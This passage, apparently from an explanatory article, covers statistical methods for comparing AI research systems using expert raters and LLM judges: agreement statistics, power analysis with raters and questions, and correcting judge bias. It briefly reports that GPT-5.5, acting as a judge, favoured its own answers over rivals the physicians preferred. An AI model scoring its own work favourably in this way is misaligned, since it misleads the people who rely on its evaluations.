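|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

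The scientists' percentage agreement was higher on correctness than on significance, but their kappa was slightly lower. The published figures imply that they called roughly 89% of the criticisms correct. Two people who each labeled 89% correct at random would agree about 80% of the time, and kappa counts only agreement beyond that. Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for lopsided ratings, estimates chance agreement at only about 20%, so it is much higher than kappa.

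If both scientists called criticisms wrong equally often, the two figures imply that when one did so, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. The high percentage of agreement comes mostly from the easy cases, in which both accept a sound criticism. Neither figure shows an editor this directly, but a small table of how often both accepted a criticism, both rejected it, or they disagreed would do so without any special statistic.

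Scores clustered at the top of the scale have a similar effect. If every report gets a 4 or a 5, the raters never differ by more than one point, but kappa and the ICC may be close to zero because the scores vary so little. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two blinded experts rated 21 AI-written analysis plans for the same lung cancer task on a seven-point scale. Their scores differed by an average of only 0.67 points, but the ICC was −0.15.

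Yao and colleagues explain that an ICC can fall below zero in a small sample when the items are alike and the raters differ. They also point out that the experts' ratings differed by more than the 0.39-point gap between the two kinds of AI system. This warning is useful but doesn't settle whether the systems differ, because averaging over enough plans could reveal a gap smaller than the typical disagreement between experts. The 95% interval for the difference between the systems is better evidence. It runs from −0.04 to 0.90, so the systems may be about equal or almost a point apart.

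### When two experts choose between reports

Absolute ratings mix preference with harshness, but experts can still disagree often when they only have to choose the better of two reports. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), Artiles, Weiss and colleagues recruited 50 paid participants online, all with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Five participants judged each of ten pairs of research reports written by an AI pipeline, without being told how the underlying ideas had been generated. Two participants who saw the same pair agreed only 58% of the time.

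With two reports to choose from, guessing produces 50% agreement. Kappa corrects for this, so 58% becomes (0.58 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.16. The sample was also so small that if all 50 participants had tossed coins, they would have reached 58% or more about 9% of the time.

The average also doesn't show how the disagreement was spread across the pairs. Nine pairs that split 4 to 1 and one that split 3 to 2 would give exactly 58%, and nearly every pair would have a clear favourite. Three unanimous pairs and seven that split 3 to 2 would also give 58%, but then three reports would be plainly better than their rivals and the other seven pairs would be nearly tied. Publishing the votes for each pair takes one line and removes the ambiguity.

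Experts sometimes agree more than this on AI reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and kappa was 0.43. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. That is much stronger agreement than the similar-looking result from Artiles and colleagues, because three people guessing would be unanimous only 25% of the time.

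Agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, and 0.35 for the arts. Reports on law probably contain more that an expert can check than reports on the arts. The participants in Artiles and colleagues' study judged research, which should also be partly checkable, but each person saw only one pair of reports and may not have known the topic well. The reports they compared may also have been closer in quality.

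An LLM judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not the upper limit it is often treated as. The judge used by Artiles and colleagues agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual participants between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on how the votes split, because the majority view is less erratic than one person's. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge's advantage over a typical participant is uncertain.

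### Error or a legitimate difference

An agreement statistic measures how much raters differ but not why. Some disagreement is error, as when a rater misreads a sentence, gets tired or clicks the wrong button. Showing each rater a few reports twice helps to measure this. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions to check each annotator's consistency. If raters contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict one another, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more ratings is a good remedy.

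The same study found a different problem with ratings of whether an answer stayed within the scope of the question. One annotator marked 1 of the 30 outputs below target, and another marked 13. The researchers traced this to different readings of the rubric. The right response is to rewrite it and have people rate those outputs again, because more raters would not have made the rubric clearer.

Missing information can also divide experts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the medical question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer and more complete questions should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous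 wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

Differences in how harshly physicians rated overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in Borgohain and Mariathas's data, far less than the example of the Spanish plume reviewers might suggest. Yes-or-no criteria probably leave less room for personal standards than a five-point scale does. The criteria accounted for another 15.8% of the variation. The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality between the answers.

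The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had the same rubric and a 90-minute training session, and their disagreements were not due to carelessness. They agreed least on whether a response was clear about the AI's limits, where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20. Expert C gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5. When Expert A gave a 4, C gave the same response a 2 in 96% of cases.

Interviews showed that the gap came from different standards. Expert C gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues see this as a real conflict of values, and conclude that an average of the two scores represents neither expert's view.

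That is largely right, but a different rubric could have avoided part of the conflict. C's scores hardly varied, so the negative alpha mostly reflects a nearly constant gap between the experts, not opposite opinions of particular responses. The rubric could have asked separately whether each response contained an explicit reminder, and both experts could have given the same answer. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder was necessary, but readers would have known what they disagreed about.

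The cause of a disagreement should determine what a study publishes:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do and publish |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and fatigue | Raters contradict themselves on repeated reports | Average the ratings, and give the self-agreement rate |
| An unclear rubric | Raters' reasons show different readings of the same words | Rewrite and re-rate, and publish agreement before and after |
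| A disputed fact | One rater cites evidence that the other missed | Let raters see the evidence and revise, and publish both sets of scores |
| Different standards or needs | Raters accept the same facts and still prefer different reports | Keep the original scores, and publish each rater's results and reasons |

Having raters discuss a disagreement until they agree is useful when it concerns a factual error, but when the raters have different needs, the agreed score may only reflect who argued more confidently. High agreement after training doesn't guarantee that the ratings are right either. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), three evaluators scored 40 AI-written literature surveys with a shared rubric and reached an average kappa above 0.80. This shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but they may still all miss the same fault.

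When experts legitimately differ, their individual results may be more useful than the average. In the Spanish plume study, Reviewer A gave Claude 4.4 for usefulness and Reviewer B gave it 2.3. A published average of 3.35 would suggest that both had found it moderately useful.

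## How many experts and questions are enough

Adding experts makes a panel's average score less variable, but each one requires hours of specialist reading. Fifteen experts is a good starting point, since a panel of that size is realistic for many teams and the CoDaS study used one. Whether fifteen experts can detect a real difference depends on how large it is and how many questions they cover. People planning a study tend to think much less about the number of questions.

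### Fifteen independent judgments

Suppose fifteen experts each take a different question, read a report by System A and one by System B, and pick the better one. As with the fifteen guesses in the blinding test, at least twelve experts must pick the same system for the result to be significant (p = 0.035).

Twelve out of fifteen experts is 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 52% to 96%, so experts in general could be almost evenly divided or almost unanimous.

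The next table gives the chance that fifteen judgments will show A to be significantly better, and roughly how many judgments would raise it to 80%. Both columns use the exact test.

| Experts in general who prefer A | Chance that 15 judgments detect it | Judgments needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4% | 800 |
| 60% | 9% | 200 |
| 70% | 30% | 50 |
| 80% | 65% | 20 |
| 85% | 82% | 15 |

A study of this size reliably detects a preference only when at least about 85% of experts would pick the same system. Most buyers would consider 70% a clear preference, but the study would miss it more than two times out of three. When the share is half as far from 50%, a study needs roughly four times as many judgments to detect it.

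Ties make this worse, because a comparison without a winner adds nothing to the count. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the time and lost 14.7%, so about 40% of the comparisons were ties. Fifteen such comparisons would produce about nine winners, and one system would have to win eight of those nine for the difference to be statistically significant. A study of that size would usually fail to detect even this gap, the widest on accuracy between any two systems in the study by Feng and colleagues. Gemini beat Claude 28.5% of the time and lost 26.4%. If that lead is real, confirming it would take more than 5,000 comparisons with a winner.

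### Fifteen raters who score both systems

Scores usually contain more information than a choice between two reports. The simplest analysis is to subtract each rater's average score for B from their average score for A, then test whether the mean of the fifteen gaps differs from zero. The test's power depends on the standardised difference, which is the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

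A study with fifteen raters has 80% power to detect a standardised difference of about 0.78, which is a lead of 0.78 points if the raters' gaps have a standard deviation of one point. That is a large effect for psychology, where *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) gives 0.4 as typical. Detecting 0.4 takes 51 people who each experience both conditions, and detecting 0.3 takes 89. Fifteen raters would detect a standardised difference of 0.4 about 30% of the time.

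Using a standardised difference from one study to plan another is risky, because its size depends on how many measurements are averaged for each person. Brysbaert and Stevens show this with data from 1,020 people who had to recognise words on a screen. A brief hint shown beforehand made them about 16 milliseconds faster. The standardised difference was 0.19 when the researchers averaged each person's times over 20 words and 0.87 when they averaged over all 420. The effect in milliseconds was much the same, but averaging over more words removed noise from each person's result. Likewise, an expert panel can reach a standardised difference of 0.78 more easily if each expert rates ten questions instead of one.

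This test also treats the questions as fixed, so a significant result applies only to the reports that the raters read.

### Adding the questions

To draw conclusions about questions outside the study, the calculation has to include the variation between questions. Suppose every rater scores both systems on every question. Each score is then the sum of six parts: the system's average quality, the rater's harshness, the question's difficulty, the rater's preference for that system, the system's particular strength or weakness on that question, and a residual for everything else, such as a lapse of attention.

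If you subtract a rater's score for B from their score for A on the same question, the rater's harshness and the question's difficulty cancel out. Taste, luck and the residual remain. Each enters once for A and once for B, so its variance counts twice in the variance of the difference.

The three parts then shrink at different rates as the study grows. A rater's taste stays the same from one question to the next, so only more raters can average it out. A system's luck on a question is the same for everyone who reads that report, so only more questions can average it out. The residual is new each time, so every additional reading reduces it. With *R* raters and *Q* questions, this gives:

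Var(difference) = 2 × [*V*rater / *R* + *V*question / *Q* + *V*residual / (*R* × *Q*)]

*V*rater is the rater-by-system variance, *V*question is the question-by-system variance and *V*residual is the residual variance. The square root of the result is the standard error of the difference between the systems.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives equivalent formulas for this and many other designs, along with a free online power calculator. The paper codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes its versions of *V*rater and *V*question half as large as the ones here. If these variances are entered unchanged, the calculator will underestimate power.

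As an illustration, suppose the variances on a five-point scale are 0.2 for raters, 0.3 for questions and 0.5 for the residual. The true gap between the systems would then vary from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.77 points. These values are invented, but the rater variance is not unreasonably high. The Spanish plume reviewers' disagreement over Claude and Codex suggests a rater-by-system variance of about 0.3, although that estimate comes from only two reviewers.

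With fifteen raters and three questions, the variance is 2 × (0.2/15 + 0.3/3 + 0.5/45), or 0.249, so the standard error is 0.50 points. The three questions account for four-fifths of that variance.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) puts it at about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time. Here, the minimum detectable difference is 1.4 points.

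Even this is too optimistic. The multiplier of 2.8 is right only if researchers know the spread, but they have to estimate it from the data, and three questions give a very poor estimate of how much questions vary. Judd and colleagues allow for this with a t-distribution, which sets a stricter threshold when there is little information about the spread. In this example, their method raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 4.8 and the minimum detectable difference to about 2.4 points, such as an average of 4.6 for one system and 2.2 for the other.

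The table compares this design with some alternatives. When raters read different questions, *Q* is the total number of questions, and the residual variance is divided by the total number of pairs read.

| Design | Questions | Pairs of reports read | Detectable difference, simple formula | Detectable difference, t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 raters, all on the same 3 questions | 3 | 45 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
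| 30 raters, all on the same 3 questions | 3 | 90 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 15 raters, all on the same 10 questions | 10 | 150 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 groups of 3 raters, 3 questions for each group | 15 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 15 raters, 2 different questions each | 30 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 15 raters, 3 different questions each | 45 | 45 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Doubling the panel from fifteen raters to thirty doubles the reading but achieves almost nothing. Giving each of the fifteen raters two questions that no other rater gets cuts the reading by a third and makes it possible to detect a much smaller difference.

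### Why extra raters cannot replace questions

Adding raters can't remove the error that comes from which three questions happened to be chosen. In the example, the standard error can't fall below √(2 × 0.3/3), or 0.45 points, however many raters there are, and fifteen raters already bring it down to 0.50.

Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments where people respond to a sample of words or faces. Clark warned about it in 1973, but Judd and colleagues found in 2017 that many researchers still believed enough participants would guarantee adequate power. Their charts show that when the number of stimuli is small, power levels off as participants are added, sometimes far below 100%. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

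Ignoring the variation between questions also produces false discoveries. Suppose the two systems are equally good across all possible questions, and the variances are the ones above. A by-rater test, which averages each rater's scores for each system and tests whether the mean gap differs from zero, should find a significant difference 5% of the time. With three questions, it would find one about 36% of the time with fifteen raters and about 50% of the time with thirty. The larger panel measures the gap on those three questions more precisely, so a gap that arises only from the choice of questions is more likely to reach significance.

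That is ten times the intended rate. Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that considered only the participants or only the words also exceeded the intended rate by a factor of at least ten.

A second team that wants to check a result should therefore write new questions. Reusing the original questions with new experts would mostly reproduce the same chance effects from the choice of questions. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new stimuli for this reason, and often more of them.

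If every rater gets different questions, the study can't measure their agreement. It also needs many more reports, although generating a report is usually cheap compared with having a specialist read it. Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which groups of participants each share a set of stimuli. The five groups of three in the table follow this plan, covering fifteen questions and giving every report three readers, with no more reading than in the first design. Each group can also consist of specialists in one field.

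Running each system more than once per question helps a little. It reduces the part of the question-by-system variance that comes from chance variation between reports, but not the part that comes from real differences in what each system is good at.

### When a weak study finds a difference

A significant difference is usually less convincing when it comes from a study with few raters, because a study with low statistical power can reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the difference.

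Suppose again that a study collects fifteen judgments, and that 60% of experts really prefer A. The study finds A significantly better only if at least twelve experts choose it, so the smallest share it can report with a significant result is 80%. The average share in such results is 82%. That is 32 points above an even split, more than three times the true lead of 10 points. If 70% of experts really prefer A, the average share in significant results is 84%, and the reported lead is 1.7 times the true one.

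Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate the chance that a significant result favours the wrong side, here B. With fifteen judgments, that chance is about 2% if the true preference is 60%, but about one in eight if it is 55%.

The same thing happens with scores. In the study with fifteen raters and three questions, a true lead of half a point equals one standard error, so the study has 17% power by the simple formula. Estimates that reach significance average about 1.2 points, roughly two and a half times the true lead. A company could publish that figure in good faith, and a better study would then make the product look as if it had got worse.

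With 80% power, statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect by only 12% on average. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration starts to be a problem when power falls below about 50%, and errors of direction when it falls below about 10%. A large sample doesn't prevent these errors if the true effect is small enough. For example, they discuss a published analysis of 2,972 people, which found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex ratio rarely change it by more than one or two points. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from that study would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong direction 19% of the time.

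All these figures require a guess at the true difference, and critics of the method doubt that they help much with planning. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. For fifteen judgments, that is 80% preferring one product. It is easier to calculate and needs no guess, so it is sensible to publish it with any small study. Readers who doubt that 80% of experts prefer one of two good products will then know to distrust the size of the result. But the critical effect size doesn't show how far a particular true difference would be inflated, so it is worth doing both calculations.

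### Planning a study

The first step is to decide the smallest difference that matters, based on what someone will do with the result. A university choosing between two subscriptions at the same price might care about a lead of a quarter of a point, while one with hundreds of staff trained on System A might switch only for a full point. A large value chosen to make the study affordable doesn't reflect what matters to the person deciding. Gelman and Carlin warn that even a value chosen for its practical importance may be larger than the true difference, in which case the study will probably find nothing. That is acceptable if nobody would have acted on a smaller difference.

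The next step is to estimate the three variances, usually from a pilot. The expected lead should not come from the pilot, because a lead estimated from a few reports is mostly noise, and teams are more likely to go ahead with a full study when that lead happens to be large. The variance estimates are uncertain too, especially the question-by-system variance, which measures how much the gap between systems varies from question to question. With ten questions, its 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it, so it is prudent to plan for about twice the estimate.

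Simulation then shows how much power a proposed design would have:

1. Set the true lead to the smallest difference that matters, and choose the three variances.
2. Draw a random taste for each rater, a random advantage for each question and a residual for each reading, and add them up to make scores.
3. Round the scores to the real scale, and delete some to allow for raters who drop out.
4. Analyse the invented data with exactly the test planned for the real study.
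5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

Running the same simulation with a true lead of zero can check the planned test. If more than about 5% of the results are significant, something is wrong with the test. This would reveal the problem with averaging over questions and comparing raters before the study begins.

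Simulation takes more effort than a formula but is safer. For 40 participants in the word-recognition experiment, the formula behind the online calculator gave about 96 words, after allowing for lost data. But when Brysbaert and Stevens drew smaller samples from the real data and simulated studies from them, 40 participants and 100 words gave a power of only 70%. The shortfall may be smaller for expert ratings, because reaction times are unusually noisy. However, ratings have other problems that the formula doesn't account for, such as scores crowded at the top of the scale.

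The last step is to compare designs that cost the same. If half a point is the smallest difference that matters and the illustrative variances are correct, thirty experts with three different questions each would be about enough. Reading the 180 reports would take them around 48 hours in total at the pace of Hwang and colleagues' annotators. Doubling the question-by-system variance would raise the detectable difference only from 0.51 to 0.56 points, because the study covers 90 questions.

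Recruiting experts can take more work than the reading itself. For the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. At that rate, recruiting a panel of fifteen would take about 1,200 invitations. The physicians who took part finished only 58% of their assigned comparisons on average, so a plan that needs every rating will probably fail.

If the budget can't cover the necessary design, dropping a system is often the best way to save money. Brysbaert and Stevens advise researchers who add conditions to increase the number of observations in proportion, because otherwise each comparison uses less data. A study of four systems has six pairs to compare, but a team that mainly wants to know whether to replace A with B may need only that one comparison.

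### What a small panel is good for

Fifteen experts can reliably detect large differences between systems, and such differences do occur. A system that invents references or ignores half of each question will lose to a competent one in far more than 85% of comparisons, so a study doesn't need 200 experts to show that it is worse.

With the illustrative variances, a study with fifteen raters and three questions has 80% power to detect a lead of 0.67 points if its conclusion is limited to the reports they rated. For a conclusion about questions in general, the lead would have to be 2.4 points. The narrower conclusion is useful when the choice is between specific reports, for example when an organisation has commissioned two reviews of the same topic and must decide which to publish.

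Small panels are also good at finding faults. If 20% of a system's reports have a certain serious fault, and fifteen experts who can recognise it each read a different report, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them sees it. If none of them does, the fault may still be common, because even at a rate of 18%, all fifteen reports would be free of it about one time in twenty.

A small panel can also test the instructions and estimate the variances for a larger study. It is least useful for ranking good systems that are similar in quality, which is what most published comparisons try to do.

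### Adding an LLM judge

An LLM judge can rate thousands of reports for the price of a few expert hours. Feng and colleagues tested whether LLMs could replace the experts by giving three of the models in their study the same questions and pairs of answers as the physicians, in the text-only format and with the same blinding.

The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how the other systems ranked. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so tau shows how many of the six a judge and the physicians put in the same order.

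| Judge | Average tau over five dimensions | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three as a jury | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

A random ranking would get three pairs right on average. GPT-5.5 did worse, largely because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked it last on every dimension. Combining the judges into a jury didn't solve the problem. The judges were also overconfident, reporting wider margins between systems than the physicians did.

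These correlations slightly overstate the failure. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a second panel might easily have reversed their order, and with four systems, one swapped pair changes tau by 0.33. The judges also worked with minimal reasoning and no examples or detailed rubric. An improved setup might do considerably better, but testing it would still require expert ratings.

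Collecting more machine ratings can't reveal the judge's bias. If a judge prefers A's reports, they may be better, or the judge may favor long reports with many headings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's comparisons alone can't show which explanation is right. In its tests of fifteen judges, the preference for wordy answers was strong among cheap models and absent among the most advanced ones, so a team has to check the judge it uses, which it can do with a few trusted human labels. Han and colleagues also warn that a judge without specialist knowledge may miss a subtle gap in a research report's reasoning or a misread technical result.

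A judge's errors can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose 90% of A's reports are sound and 80% of B's are, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of sound reports and 80% of unsound ones. It will pass 74% of A's reports and 68% of B's, so A's lead shrinks from ten percentage points to six. Now suppose the judge recognises 90% of B's sound reports because B's style is easier to follow. It will pass 76% of B's reports, and B will appear to be ahead.

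*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such estimates by measuring the judge's error rates on reports that people have already labelled. Weaker judges require more labels. A judge that is right 60% of the time requires roughly ten times as many as one that is right 90% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between models, as in the example. The labelled set should therefore include enough reports from every system. Error rates may also differ between easy and hard reports, and the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can treat these groups separately.

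### Correcting many machine ratings with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a general way to combine the two kinds of rating. The judge rates a large number of report pairs, and experts rate a random sample from the same population, which the judge rates as well. The judge's average over the large set gives a first estimate. The average difference between experts and judge on the shared pairs then estimates the judge's bias, and adding it corrects the first estimate:

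Corrected lead = judge's average lead + average of (expert's lead − judge's lead)

Suppose an LLM judge compares systems A and B on 1,000 questions and gives A a lead of 0.60 points. On 50 other questions, rated by both experts and the judge, the experts' lead for A is 0.25 points smaller than the judge's, so the corrected lead is 0.35 points. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the 50 questions are a random sample. If someone picks the most interesting questions for the experts, the correction applies only to interesting questions.

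A poor judge does no harm to the average but adds noise. The standard remedy is to give the judge's ratings less weight when they track the experts' ratings badly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with the best weight and a very large number of machine ratings, the expert ratings become worth more by this factor:

Gain = 1 / (1 − correlation²)

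The correlation is between the expert's and the judge's ratings of the same items.

| Correlation | Gain | What 50 expert ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 263 |

The gain is modest unless the correlation is very high, and disagreement among the experts prevents it from getting that high. If the reliability of one expert's rating is 0.3, even a judge that perfectly predicted the experts' shared opinion would have a correlation of √0.3, or 0.55, with a single expert. The gain would then be at most 1.43, however many reports the judge read.

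Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for the most important case, where the system under test may be better than the judge. The limit applies to tasks where each answer is right or wrong. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the system's answers, an unbiased method of this kind can be at most as precise as using twice as many human labels without the judge.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge makes ten mistakes when grading them. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten good ones, half of its rejections are mistaken, and the gain is 1.8. If it misses five wrong answers and rejects five good ones, the gain is only 1.25. A judge that approved everything would also be correct 90% of the time but would add no information. High agreement with experts is therefore a poor guide to how much expert work a judge can save.

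The limit has exceptions. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain is a factor of four, and it can be higher when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Checking whether a cited paper exists is easier than writing a literature review, so a judge could save experts a lot of time on that task. It is much less obvious that judging whether a review has missed the most important line of research is easier than writing a good review.

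Dorner and colleagues ran tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations and found that gains above two were rare and occurred mainly when a strong model judged a much weaker one. The models they used are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

The condition in the proof often doesn't hold for pairwise comparisons between two good systems, because each system wins only about half the time and a judge can easily agree with experts more often than that. The gain is still small, however. When wins are evenly split and there are no ties, a judge that agrees with individual experts on 70% of pairs has a correlation of 0.4 with them, so the gain is 1.19. With that judge, fifteen expert judgments are equivalent to about eighteen. Agreement would have to reach about 85% to double the value of the expert ratings, and experts rarely agree with one another that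 often.

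## Testing whether one system beats another

Once the experts have scored the reports, the next step is to test whether System A's lead is more than chance. Most mistakes at this stage come from running the wrong test, or too many tests, on good ratings.

### Before and after the scores arrive

A study with four systems, seven quality dimensions and a few doubtful ratings allows hundreds of analyses, and some of them will probably favour the system that the team hopes will win. The team can guard against this by writing down one main dimension, one main comparison and the rules for excluding ratings before anyone sees a score. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) quotes the statistician John Tukey, who saw "no real alternative" in most confirmatory studies to a single main question, which for him included the analysis.

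The plan can be short. For example, the main result might be A's lead over B in usefulness, and the analyst might drop a rater's scores for a question only if the rater didn't finish both reports.

Some problems with ratings cannot be foreseen. *OMAKASE* (Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues, 2026) tested a research assistant that reads a researcher's project documents and sends short suggestions drawn from longer AI reports. One of the 11 participants had submitted the old and current versions of a document in the wrong order, so the researchers dropped that person's ratings of the suggestions and reported doing so. Few people would object to that exclusion, but when one is more debatable, it is better to publish the result both with and without the disputed ratings.

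The next step is to plot every rating. A useful chart has a panel for each question, with a line for each rater joining their score for A to their score for B. A rater who used the scale backwards will have lines that slope the opposite way from everyone else's, and many fives suggest that the scale was too short.

### The gap and its interval

The analyst should compare the systems' scores from the same rater on the same question, so that differences in question difficulty and rater harshness cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a fictional example in which two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on a mathematics test, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 2.5-point gap is 0.7 points. Ignoring the pairing would give an estimate of 1.0. In this example, pairing halves the variance,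 as doubling the number of questions would.

Miller recommends publishing the gap with its own 95% interval, here 1.2 to 3.8 points. Separate error bars on the two averages are a poor substitute because they include the variation that pairing removes. Siangliulue and colleagues report that Omakase's suggestions averaged 6.01 out of 7 for actionability, against 4.15 for a section of the longer report, with a standard deviation for each. Readers can calculate the gap of 1.86 points but not its interval, which depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated.

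### Why sixty scores are not sixty observations

Suppose fifteen experts each score four of System A's reports. The most common error is to analyse the sixty scores as independent observations. A harsh rater will tend to give all four reports low scores, so a fourth score from the same person adds less information than a first score from someone new.

Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a pet-food company that tests two recipes for 28 days. The test covers 56 meals but only seven cats, so the sample is less adequate than it first appears.

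The design effect measures how much information is lost. If each rater gives *m* scores:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

The correlation is between scores from the same rater. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent scores that would be equally informative.

| Correlation | Design effect | What 60 scores from 15 raters are worth |
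|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 15 |

Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four physicians each recruited 32 patients. With a correlation of only 0.017, the 128 patients provided as much information as 84 independent patients, and power fell from 80% to 61%. Restoring 80% power would have taken almost 80 patients from each of the four physicians, or ten from each of 16.

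When each rater scores both systems, the rater's harshness cancels out of the gap between the two scores (A minus B). The correlation that matters is then between one rater's gaps on different questions. With the illustrative variances used earlier for planning (0.2 for raters, 0.3 for questions and 0.5 for the residual), that correlation is 0.2. If each of the fifteen raters has four questions that nobody else reads, the design effect is 1.6, so the sixty gaps carry about as much information as 38 independent ones.

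If all fifteen raters read the same four questions, the gaps also cluster by question, with fifteen gaps in each cluster and a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster. The design effect becomes 1 + 3 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.3, or 5.8, so the sixty gaps carry about as much information as ten independent ones. A test that treated all sixty as independent would find a significant difference between two equally good systems more than 40% of the time.

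Errors of this size may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones. Remedies are easy to find. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses only methods that are decades old.

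### Averaging and resampling

The simplest remedy is to reduce each cluster to one number. With fifteen raters, this gives fifteen average gaps between the systems, and an ordinary t-test on those gaps is valid if every rater had different questions. Siangliulue and colleagues tested whether Omakase's research questions fitted the current stage of a project. Participants rated questions based on the old and current versions of their own documents, and the researchers similarly reduced each person's ratings to one median per version.

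Averaging by question instead leaves individual raters' preferences in the result. *Explainable Innovation Engine* (Meng, 2026) compared an AI system with a plain chatbot on 100 questions in each of six fields. Five experts per field scored both answers, and Meng averaged their scores for each question before running a paired t-test. If one of the five strongly prefers the new system's style, that preference affects all 100 score differences. With the illustrative variances, such a test would give a standard error of about 0.09 points, while the true standard error for experts in general would be 0.30. The conclusion should therefore be limited to those five experts.

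Another remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For a study where each rater has different questions, it works like this:

1. Draw fifteen raters at random from the fifteen in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all of each chosen rater's scores together, and calculate A's average lead.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the leads is the interval.

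When raters share questions, the analyst can resample both raters and questions. Resampling individual scores would repeat the original error of treating them as independent.

The bootstrap works badly with few clusters. In the invented table at the start, A's leads on three questions were +1.33, −0.33 and −0.33, and the t-test gave an interval from −2.2 to +2.6. The bootstrap interval runs from −0.33 to +1.33, which is the full range of averages that resampling those questions can produce. It looks far more precise only because it leaves out every question that wasn't in the study. With fewer than about ten raters or questions, a t-test on averages is usually safer.

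### The mixed model in the Omakase study

A mixed model keeps every rating and estimates several sources of variation at once. Ten of the Omakase participants rated two responses to each of 12 questions, which made 240 ratings per dimension. From Siangliulue and colleagues' description, the model for each dimension is:

rating = baseline + *b* × response type + participant + item + residual

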